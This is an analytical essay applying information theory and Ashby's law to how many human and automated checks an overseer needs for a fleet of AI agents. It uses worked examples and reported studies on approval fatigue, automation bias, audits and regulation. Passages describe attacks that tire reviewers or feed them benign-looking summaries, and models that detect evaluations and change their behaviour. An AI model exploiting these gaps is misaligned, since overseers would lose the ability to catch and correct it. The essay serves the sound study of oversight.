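X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the state of the controller, which determines its action. ΔH is the amount by which the action reduces the system's entropy. "Open" means the best the controller can do without looking at the system, and "closed" means what it can do when it looks first. I(X;C), the mutual information, measures how much the controller has learned about X. For each bit it learns, the controller can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed without looking.

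Their example is a system with two states, 0 and 1. The controller can leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, the entropy is one bit. A controller that can't observe the state can't reduce the entropy, because flipping an unknown state gives another unknown state. A controller with a perfect sensor can leave every 0 alone and flip every 1. The state is then always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy.

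Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, repeat the example with a sensor that makes mistakes. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits, so the controller can remove only that much entropy, and the system ends up in state 1 10% of the time. If the sensor is wrong half the time, the controller removes no entropy. If the sensor is always wrong, it supplies a full bit and the controller removes a full bit of entropy, but the system always ends up in state 1. Its state is steady but never the desired one, like that of the water-bath that boils every day.

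If the controller had a third action that set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it would not need a sensor, and the open-loop term would be one bit. This term resembles K, Ashby's allowance for buffering. In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd define it as the largest reduction that blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, because a controller that has looked at the system no longer faces the original distribution. An overseer of AI could take such a blind action by restoring every machine to a known good copy each night. This can remove many faults that nobody has noticed, though it cannot recall a message already sent.

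### Errors that grow

So far a late answer has been as good as a prompt one. This is wrong for an unstable system, in which an error left alone gets bigger. Control theorists have a theorem for this case, the data-rate theorem. Suppose an error grows by a factor a in each step unless somebody corrects it. To keep the error bounded, the channel from the system to the controller must carry

R > log₂ a bits per step

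Between one message and the next, the range of possible errors grows by a factor of a. The controller can learn from an R-bit message which of 2ᴿ equal parts of that range contains the error. If 2ᴿ is smaller than a, the range widens faster than the messages can narrow it, however well the controller is designed.

*Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) traces the history of the result through Tatikonda and Mitter, who studied disturbances of limited size, and Nair and Evans, who extended the analysis to arbitrarily large disturbances. When several quantities are unstable, their requirements add up, so R must exceed the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit this form to Nair and Evans. Quantities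 that settle down by themselves add nothing to the sum.

If an error doubles every minute, the overseer needs more than one bit a minute. If the overseer checks only once an hour, the error grows by a factor of 2⁶⁰ between checks, and each check must provide more than 60 bits. A person who handles 10 bits a second can take in 60 bits in six seconds, but all 60 bits have to describe the same quantity. The overseer would have to measure the error to about one part in a billion billion and correct it just as finely. New disturbances also grow during the hour, and one that enters in the first minute will be more than 10¹⁷ times larger by the end. Hourly supervision is therefore hopeless, even though it requires the same average rate of information as checking every minute.

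An overseer who barely meets the data-rate requirement may keep the system stable and still let it leave the acceptable set. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that the smallest number of distinct messages that can stabilize the system is the whole-number part of a, plus one. If a is below two, one bit per step is enough, and it can simply report whether the error is positive or negative. Suppose that a is 1.9 and that each step adds a new disturbance of at most one unit. With one bit per step, the controller can only guarantee to keep the error within 20 units. With two bits, it can guarantee to keep it within about 1.9 units.

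Delay has a similar effect. Kostina and colleagues show that a constant delay does not increase the number of messages needed, but each step of delay multiplies the deviations by a, the factor by which an uncorrected error grows per step. If the error doubles every minute, a reviewer who always responds ten minutes late faces deviations about a thousand times larger.

If an error keeps doubling, and the acceptable limit is a thousand times its size when someone could first notice it, the overseer has about ten doublings in which to act. That is about ten minutes if the error doubles every minute and ten weeks if it doubles every week. Raising the limit tenfold adds only a little over three doublings.

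This form of the theorem applies to linear systems, in which the growth factor stays the same however large the error becomes. A faulty instruction that spreads from one AI system to another may grow at a constant rate at first, but it will slow down as it runs out of systems to reach. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes a matching result for holding the system at an equilibrium point, but treats global stabilisation as a fundamentally different problem. The growth factor is therefore most useful for the early part of an incident, when overseers have the best chance of stopping it.

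An overseer who makes mistakes may keep an unstable system under control on most days and still see an occasional extreme failure. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter studied unstable systems controlled over noisy channels. On many such channels, the probability of a very large deviation falls at best as a power of its size, much more slowly than in a bell curve.

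### An invented fleet of agents

The following example combines these calculations, using invented figures. A company runs AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks through actions such as running code and sending messages. The agents take 200,000 actions a day, of which 200 are harmful. Twenty reviewers each work eight hours a day and check 300 actions, spending 96 seconds on each. The example assumes that they recognise every harmful action they read, although real reviewers miss some.

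The reviewers can check 6,000 actions a day, or 3% of the total. If they choose at random, they will find about six of the 200 harmful ones. Checking every action would take 667 reviewers.

The calculation seems much more hopeful when done with entropy. Suppose there are 31 equally common kinds of harm and that actions are independent of one another. Specifying which of the day's actions are harmful takes about 2,280 bits, and specifying the kinds of harm takes another 990. One person could read a list of that total length, about 3,300 bits, in under six minutes. The reviewers also seem to have plenty of responses. Each check can end in any of 32 verdicts (harmless or one of the 31 kinds of harm), so 6,000 checks could carry up to 30,000 bits.

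But nobody has the list, and compiling it requires checking the harmless actions too. A check on a random action usually confirms that it was harmless, which was almost certain beforehand, so it yields only 0.016 bits on average. All 6,000 checks together yield about 98 bits, or 3% of the entropy. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, this is the most entropy the reviewers can remove beyond what they could remove without checking any actions. The figure of 30,000 bits measures what they could report if the answers were evenly spread, not what they will learn.

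Now the company adds an automatic filter that flags 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It flags 190 harmful actions and 3,996 harmless ones, or 4,186 in all. The twenty reviewers have time to read all of them.

| | Random checks | Filter, then people | People read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions people read per day | 6,000 | 4,186 | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions found | 6 | 190 | 200 |
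| Harmful actions missed | 194 | 10 | 0 |
| Reviewers needed for reading | 20 | 14 | 667 |

About one flagged action in 22 is harmful, so checking a flagged action yields about half a bit of information, thirty times as much as checking a random one. The filter, rather than any increase in the reviewers' speed or skill, now supplies the variety needed to tell 200,000 actions apart. For the 195,814 actions it does not flag, the reviewers have only the filter's classification.

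The plan is sensitive to the filter's performance, and only measurement can show whether a real filter could perform this well. If the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, the filter flags almost 6,200 actions, more than the reviewers can read. They would also be unable to read every flagged action if the fleet grew to about 287,000 actions a day, which would take less than a year and a half at Naito's growth rate of 30% a year.

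Reviewers must also undo the harmful actions they find. If each one takes 20 minutes to undo, the 190 they find each day will take 63 hours, or nearly eight people's time. Together with the 14 people needed for reading, that makes 22 reviewers, and the company has 20. Before the company added the filter, reviewers found so few harmful actions that repairs took only two hours a day.

If other staff do the repairs, the reviewers have about 1,800 checks a day to spare, which they could use to test the filter by sampling actions it did not flag. Only ten unflagged actions a day are harmful, so the reviewers would find about one every eleven days. If the filter got worse and missed twenty a day, they would find one every five or six days, and could need months to be sure that anything had changed. Random checks of the whole fleet are better for measuring harm than for preventing it. Six harmful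 actions in a 3% sample suggest a total of about 200, an estimate that does not depend on the filter.

### What an analyst cannot count

The entropy calculation omits any kind of harm that nobody thought to include in the list of 31. An analyst can add an "other" category, but can only guess its probability. A low count of known disturbances can therefore mean that the system is safe or that the list is incomplete. The ship exercise partly avoids this problem because it infers the size of the disturbances from successful regulation without listing them, but it covers only disturbances that have already occurred.

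When events depend on each other, the figure of 3,300 bits can be too high or the average day can be misleading. If one faulty tool causes all 200 harmful actions, the reviewers can stop them all by disabling it, and the real variety is much smaller. But events with a common cause also tend to arrive together. Twenty reviewers can read 750 flagged actions an hour, and if the fleet works the same hours as they do, an average hour brings 523. If one hour brings 2,000, they will need about five and a half more hours to clear the backlog. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, level of risk and period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Slowing down works only for actions that can wait, so it would not be enough for an error that doubles every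 minute.

The filter's mistakes may also depend on one another. Its ten misses a day could be scattered randomly, or they could include every case of one kind of harm, since each kind occurs only six or seven times a day. The filter catches 95% overall either way, but if it misses every case of one kind, the company has no defence against that kind.

Adding up the capacities of several overseers who share a source overstates what they can do together, because their checks can overlap. In *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, Cao and Feito (2012) describe how, when a controller acts repeatedly on a physical system without letting it settle in between, only information the controller doesn't already have reduces the entropy further. Similarly, if two reviewers read the same AI-written summary, neither can recover anything the summary left out.

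The count also depends on the analyst's categories. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas stand in for human reviewers and judge the same 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 as safe, leaving 38 that needed attention, while the cautious one labelled only 45 as safe, leaving 80. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People might agree more or less than this, but they would face the same borderline cases, such as installing a software package.

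The choice of unit can change the result. If the fleet's actions are grouped into tasks of 50, there are only 4,000 tasks a day, fewer than the reviewers' 6,000 checks. But reviewing whole tasks doesn't let them cover more of the fleet's work if a task takes 50 times as long to read as a single action. If some harms are visible only in a whole task, though, a reviewer who reads single actions will never find them.

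An analyst can address some of this by repeating the calculation with different categories to see whether the conclusion changes. Reading all 200,000 actions would take 33 times the reviewers' capacity, so that plan fails even if definitions of harm differ enough to double the number of harmful actions. The filtered queue takes up 70% of their capacity, so the reviewers could not keep up if a more cautious definition doubled the number of flags.

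## What human supervision achieves in practice

Real reviewers miss many of the harmful actions they read, unlike the reviewers in the invented fleet, who recognised every one. In the largest experiment so far, reviewers missed more as the requests accumulated.

### Approving one request after another

Many agents ask a person for permission before taking a risky step. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people who have to keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them.

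A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests, which is stronger evidence, although plans may contain more to disagree with. Whatever the reason, a yes-or-no answer that is "no" 39% of the time can carry 0.96 bits, while one that is "no" 3% of the time can carry 0.19. A decision about a plan can therefore give the agent about five times as much information as a decision about an individual request.

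Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that decides on requests in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of them. The published counts are enough to work out how far the two overlapped:

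| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised that to 943, because the testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A company that keeps its reviewers as a backup behind such a filter, without otherwise changing their work, should expect them to catch few of the commands the filter misses.

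The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This supports an argument by Turan, who compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions with one that sends three hundred. The second reviewer nominally supervises more actions but is more likely to approve the malicious one, so it is safest to send only some actions for review. The decline also means that the capacity C in Naito's inequality is too simple, because a reviewer who handles twice as many requests in a day may recognise fewer of the harmful ones.

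These figures warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when users interrupt it less. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than engineers protecting their own systems. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

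Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. But in August 2026 the company began making it the default for most individual users and small teams, reasoning that few people review carefully.

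Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. In Ashby's terms, an attacker who tires reviewers uses one disturbance to reduce the regulator's capacity before sending another.

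### When the AI answers first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect a rested reviewer on the first case of the day.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The errors affected diagnoses even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had learned that such models make mistakes. The trial was small, and written cases leave out much of what a doctor would learn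 from a patient.

Programmers take similar shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests omit an important case, which are the problems a reviewer is supposed to catch.

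An organisation that pays for human review gets no second opinion if the reviewer always adopts the AI's answer, because the reviewer adds no information to it.

### Supervising without approving everything

Counting approvals may understate how much experienced users supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

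The interruptions are encouraging evidence that people are paying some attention, and the most common reason for them was to supply missing context or a correction. But they don't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Intervening late also works only if somebody can reverse the action. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the invented fleet of 200,000 actions a day would take 1,600 irreversible actions daily.

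Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, excluding those that ran without a person taking part. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each of their instructions set off about ten actions. Managing other agents was the main purpose of at most 5% of sessions, since that figure also includes testing code and managing automated processes.

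*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they now see much of the work only through those tools. Anthropic uses AI more heavily than almost any other company, so these figures may indicate where others are heading rather than where they are now.

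The best evidence that people can keep up comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), which followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. If reviewers had responded to the extra work by approving much worse code, reverts would probably have increased at least slightly.

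The finding counts against the prediction that review collapses as soon as output doubles. It is weaker evidence about total harm. If 2% of changes need reverting and the number of changes grows from 1,000 to 2,000, reverts grow from 20 to 40. A company that cares about quality per change is no worse off, but one that can tolerate only 20 faulty changes a month has exceeded its limit.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Reverts therefore reveal obvious failures, such as a change that breaks the product on the day of its release. The revert rate leaves out faults that developers fix with a new change, security holes nobody has found, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Tired reviewers might notice fewer faults both before and after release, and the revert rate would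 then stay low because supervision had got worse. The order to double output may have affected the figures too, since developers can meet the target by splitting their work into smaller changes, each less likely to need reverting. Counts of outages, security flaws and customer complaints over the following year would be a better test.

### Losing the skill to intervene

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can deprive its supervisors of the practice they need. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. An operator who takes over needs practised skills and a current understanding of what the process is doing, but both come from running the process, which the machine now does.

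Machines also tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than an ordinary operator but has had less practice. Watching for rare failures is hard too, because people cannot pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can hide the problem, because they learned the work by doing it and their replacements will not have.

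*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence from four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the tool was introduced, experienced doctors working without AI found at least one growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they still carried out without AI. Because this was not a randomised trial, changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Still, the study measured how well people perform when the machine is off, which is the concern of Bainbridge's argument.

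Less direct evidence comes from a study, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who used language models to write essays. Less mental effort during a task does not prove a lasting loss of ability.

If skills decline, supervision of agents is likely to suffer. In the Claude Code data, sessions with users who appeared to be novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A model made these ratings from transcripts, so they may partly reflect how confidently people write. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a programming background, and most of the benefit came from basic competence rather than mastery.

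A company can lose such competence even if none of its employees does. Wilmers and colleagues report that a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring has been for junior technical positions, and that its managers look more for judgement and less for technical expertise. Many senior people acquired their judgement through junior work. If that work disappears, the company will eventually have to train its supervisors some other way.

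Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents improve so quickly. The Claude Code data offer some support to both sides, since users interrupted more often as they gained experience but also let more actions run without their approval.

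In a position paper with no new data, Mitchell and colleagues also raise the concern that tired reviewers' approvals could make later supervision harder. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them, including approvals. If reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward confident summaries over accurate ones. Nobody has yet measured how strong this effect is.

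### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, and intervene or stop the system. The article rarely specifies how much oversight is enough. One exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

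*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) gives August 2026 as the date these duties start to apply, which is the date in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, advises companies to check such dates against the EU's Official Journal before relying on them.

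The evidence on fatigue and bias makes parts of Article 14 look optimistic. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on AI and still followed bad advice. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies often assign people tasks they cannot perform reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

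The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers of automated decisions to have enough information and independence to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

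These conditions correspond closely to Ashby's. A company could meet them on paper and still fail because a reviewer has 96 seconds per case.

Even checking afterwards whether a reviewer could have intervened may be difficult. Janssen points out that an ordinary log records that an action happened, when, and whether the rules allowed it. To find out whether a person could have stopped the action, an investigator also needs to know who had the authority to stop it at that moment and how long they had. A log can be complete and secure against tampering and still lack this information.

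### What public authorities can do

Public authorities face the same limits on a larger scale, and their first problem is often access. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026).

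Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has expertise but few powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights states in its announcement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the institute has no statutory power and that companies work with it voluntarily. More generally, British authorities cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

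In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached the same conclusion about the institute while praising its research. The committee noted that, while companies cooperate only by choice, the institute cannot count on seeing a new model before the public does or on hearing about incidents, and a safety dispute with a company may lead to no action. It listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

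In Ashby's terms, a voluntary arrangement is a channel that the supervised company can narrow or close. The institute may be able to test a model thoroughly in most months, but it has no guaranteed capacity to do so, and the company is most likely to stop cooperating when its interests diverge from the public's. The institute's capacity to respond is also limited, because it can publish or pass on what it finds but must rely on others to act.

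The Joint Committee proposed to change this with a dedicated AI law. The law's main elements include prior approval for high-risk systems, duties for developers as well as the companies that use their products, and an independent authority able to take systems off the market (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In July 2024, the government had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill when the committee reported.

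Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six systems of AI governance and judged the US Food and Drug Administration's accountability arrangements for medical devices strong. The agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order recalls or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, none of which used generative AI. Most perform one narrow task, such as reading a certain kind of scan, so reviewers can still assess how well they work. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost cautions that the sample cannot separate the effect of a system's capability from that of well-designed institutions.

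### A single audit and a system that keeps moving

Outsiders commonly examine a system through an audit at one point in time. Janssen argues that such an audit, if it is the only form of oversight, is "in the wrong class" for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths, because it acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen describes this argument as an application of Ashby's law rather than a proof. Telukunta and colleagues take up the argument and add that certifying the software no longer certifies what it will do.

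The argument is sound for some audits and too strong for others. In Ashby's game, an auditor who acts only before deployment has to choose a column before D moves, which works only if one column gives an acceptable outcome in every row. For example, if an auditor verifies that a company's agents have no connection to the outside world, an agent cannot email a customer's data to a stranger, whatever path it chooses. The audit has confirmed a barrier, Ashby's K, and its conclusion holds until somebody changes the barrier.

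An audit that samples behaviour is much weaker. In the invented fleet, one action in a thousand is harmful. An auditor who examines 1,000 actions at random has a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones. After such a result, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is below about 0.3%, which still allows 600 harmful actions a day. The estimate also assumes that the agents will keep behaving as they did during the audit, but a new model, a new tool or a different kind of customer can change their behaviour. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so a sample from a test may not represent ordinary use.

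More frequent audits help auditors keep up with changes to a system, but they can't supply evidence that was never recorded. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a merger, and another is allowed to message the bank's traders. An auditor needs to know whether information from the documents reached the traders, and a list of permitted actions doesn't show this, however often they read it. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported any results.

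In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluation organisation METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that people had not intended. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

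Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving outside reviewers confidential access, because people who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

The review was also an audit at one point in time, and it appeared about three months after the date of the claim it assessed. It accepted that claim mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models improve, so the conclusion has to be checked again, whereas one based on strong safeguards might still hold for the next model. METR could advise and criticise, but it could not make Anthropic change anything.

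### Signs that an overseer has fallen behind

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that people can lose the ability to keep up with the systems they oversee long before any failure reveals it. An organisation therefore needs to measure its overseers as well as the systems.

Near-total approval may mean that reviewers are missing errors, but it could also mean that the agents are behaving well. To tell which, Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known errors, which they call canaries, into an agent's output and recording whether reviewers notice them. Ten can be enough to expose a serious problem, because a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors has less than one chance in a thousand of missing ten in a row. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests.

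Review time is a second check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Shorter reviews could also mean that reviewers have become more skilled or have better tools, in which case they should still catch the planted errors. Requests for further information are also useful to track, because a reviewer who stops making them when the stakes rise has probably stopped reviewing.

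A growing backlog makes it easy to see that work is arriving faster than people can deal with it, but it also shows that the agents are still waiting for an answer. "An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for people. It may be more dangerous when the queue disappears. If the number of reviewers and requests has not changed, people may have started approving without reading, or somebody may have switched the approvals off. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks disabled.

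These measurements can do harm if managers misuse them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such measurement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on long review times can leave a request open while doing something else.

For each serious problem, an organisation can record whether its own staff found it first or heard about it from a customer, a journalist or an independent researcher. The source is relatively hard for an overseer to manipulate. A company that pays researchers to find flaws will receive more outside reports, so an increase is not always a bad sign. But if outsiders keep discovering harm that has gone on for weeks, the organisation's own channel did not carry the information in time.

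## Reducing the variety that reaches the overseer

An overseer who has fallen behind does not always need more staff. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby considered how a regulator with limited resources could cope with a very large system. It might accept lower standards, increase its capacity, or discover that the disturbances vary less than they seem to. He noted that if none of these works, the organism dies, which he called "an extremely common outcome".

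### Lower standards and hidden regularities

Lowering standards enlarges the set of acceptable outcomes, and each doubling of that set reduces the variety the regulator needs by one bit. Ashby called this solution "somewhat trivial", but it can be sensible. A company that insists on perfect spelling in every email its AI agents send will use up its reviewers' time on spelling.

A long series of events needs its own standard, separate from the standard for a single event. Ashby compared a man who wins with one of his three lottery tickets to a man who is tried three times for murder and acquitted once. Each has one good result and two bad ones, but only the first has done well overall. Similarly, a company can make up for a day of clumsy emails with a month of good ones, but it cannot make up for a leak of medical records with days when nothing leaked. It therefore has to decide for each kind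 of harm whether a lower standard is tolerable.

An overseer with a fixed capacity can also choose where to use it. Ashby's examples were an ecologist who controls virus infections and leaves bacterial ones alone, and a psychotherapist who has to neglect some symptoms. The choice changes which disturbances get through, but the total amount of control is still limited.

Ashby was most interested in the third possibility, which he called finding a constraint. A constraint is a regularity that makes the real variety of disturbances smaller than it first appears. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, each of which can be in any of five conditions, such as working normally or using out-of-date data. If the agents are independent, the fleet has 5⁴⁰ possible combinations, or 93 bits. Suppose an engineer discovers that all 40 take their data from the same source and always share the same condition, so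 the fleet has only five possible conditions, or 2.3 bits, and five responses are enough.

The engineer has corrected an estimate that was far too high, without changing the fleet. In this way, discovering a constraint can turn what Ashby called "regulation impossible" into "regulation possible". He wrote that if the regulator cannot grow and the standards cannot fall, finding a constraint is the only hope.

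Repetition is a common constraint. Ashby imagined a water-bath that faces one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, warm sunshine or a cold object dropped into the water. A year might bring 400 disturbances in any of 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any regulator to store a separate plan for each. But because the same three kinds keep recurring, the bath can reuse three responses all year. A written procedure for a recurring software fault works the same way. It doesn't help with an event that happens only once, such as Ashby's example of a supernova, for which an observatory would have to plan every possibility in advance.

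A constraint can also stop holding. If the company moves ten of its agents to another data source, its five responses may no longer be enough. An attacker might break the constraint on purpose. An overseer who relies on a constraint should therefore keep checking that it holds, in this case by checking where each agent gets its data.

### Beer's attenuators and the viable system model

The British management theorist Stafford Beer built a theory of organisation on Ashby's law. Managers cannot follow everything that happens in a factory, so they depend on attenuators, such as monthly totals and reports of exceptions, to reduce the variety that reaches them. They also depend on amplifiers to turn a few decisions into many responses. For example, a general instruction can produce hundreds of different actions if staff adapt it to each case.

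A good attenuator merges only conditions that need the same response. Suppose the water-bath has four equally likely conditions: no disturbance, a draught, a cold object and sunshine. A full report of the condition carries two bits. The draught and the cold object both need heat, so a signal that means "do nothing", "heat" or "cool" carries only 1.5 bits but still lets the operator choose the right response. A warning light that distinguishes only normal from abnormal carries 0.81 bits. An operator who sees it come on does not know whether to heat or cool, so the light is useful only if there is time to go and look.

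In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), Beer set out the viable system model, a general plan for an organisation that can survive in a changing environment. It has five functions:

1. Operating units do the organisation's work.
2. Coordination keeps the units from getting in each other's way, for example by scheduling shared equipment.
3. Day-to-day management allocates resources and audits the units.
4. Development studies the outside world and plans for the future.
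5. Policy balances the needs of the present against those of the future.

Each operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale and deals with most of its own disturbances, so senior managers hear mainly about problems that a unit could not solve. Beer added an alarm for serious trouble, the algedonic signal, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Telukunta and colleagues consider it directly relevant to the oversight of AI agents because it carries severe warnings past the hierarchy, unfiltered, to somebody with the authority to act.

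### Project Cybersyn

Beer tried these ideas on a national economy. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a young engineer at Chile's state development agency, asked him to help manage the industries that Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising. By the end of the year, the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a history of the scheme.

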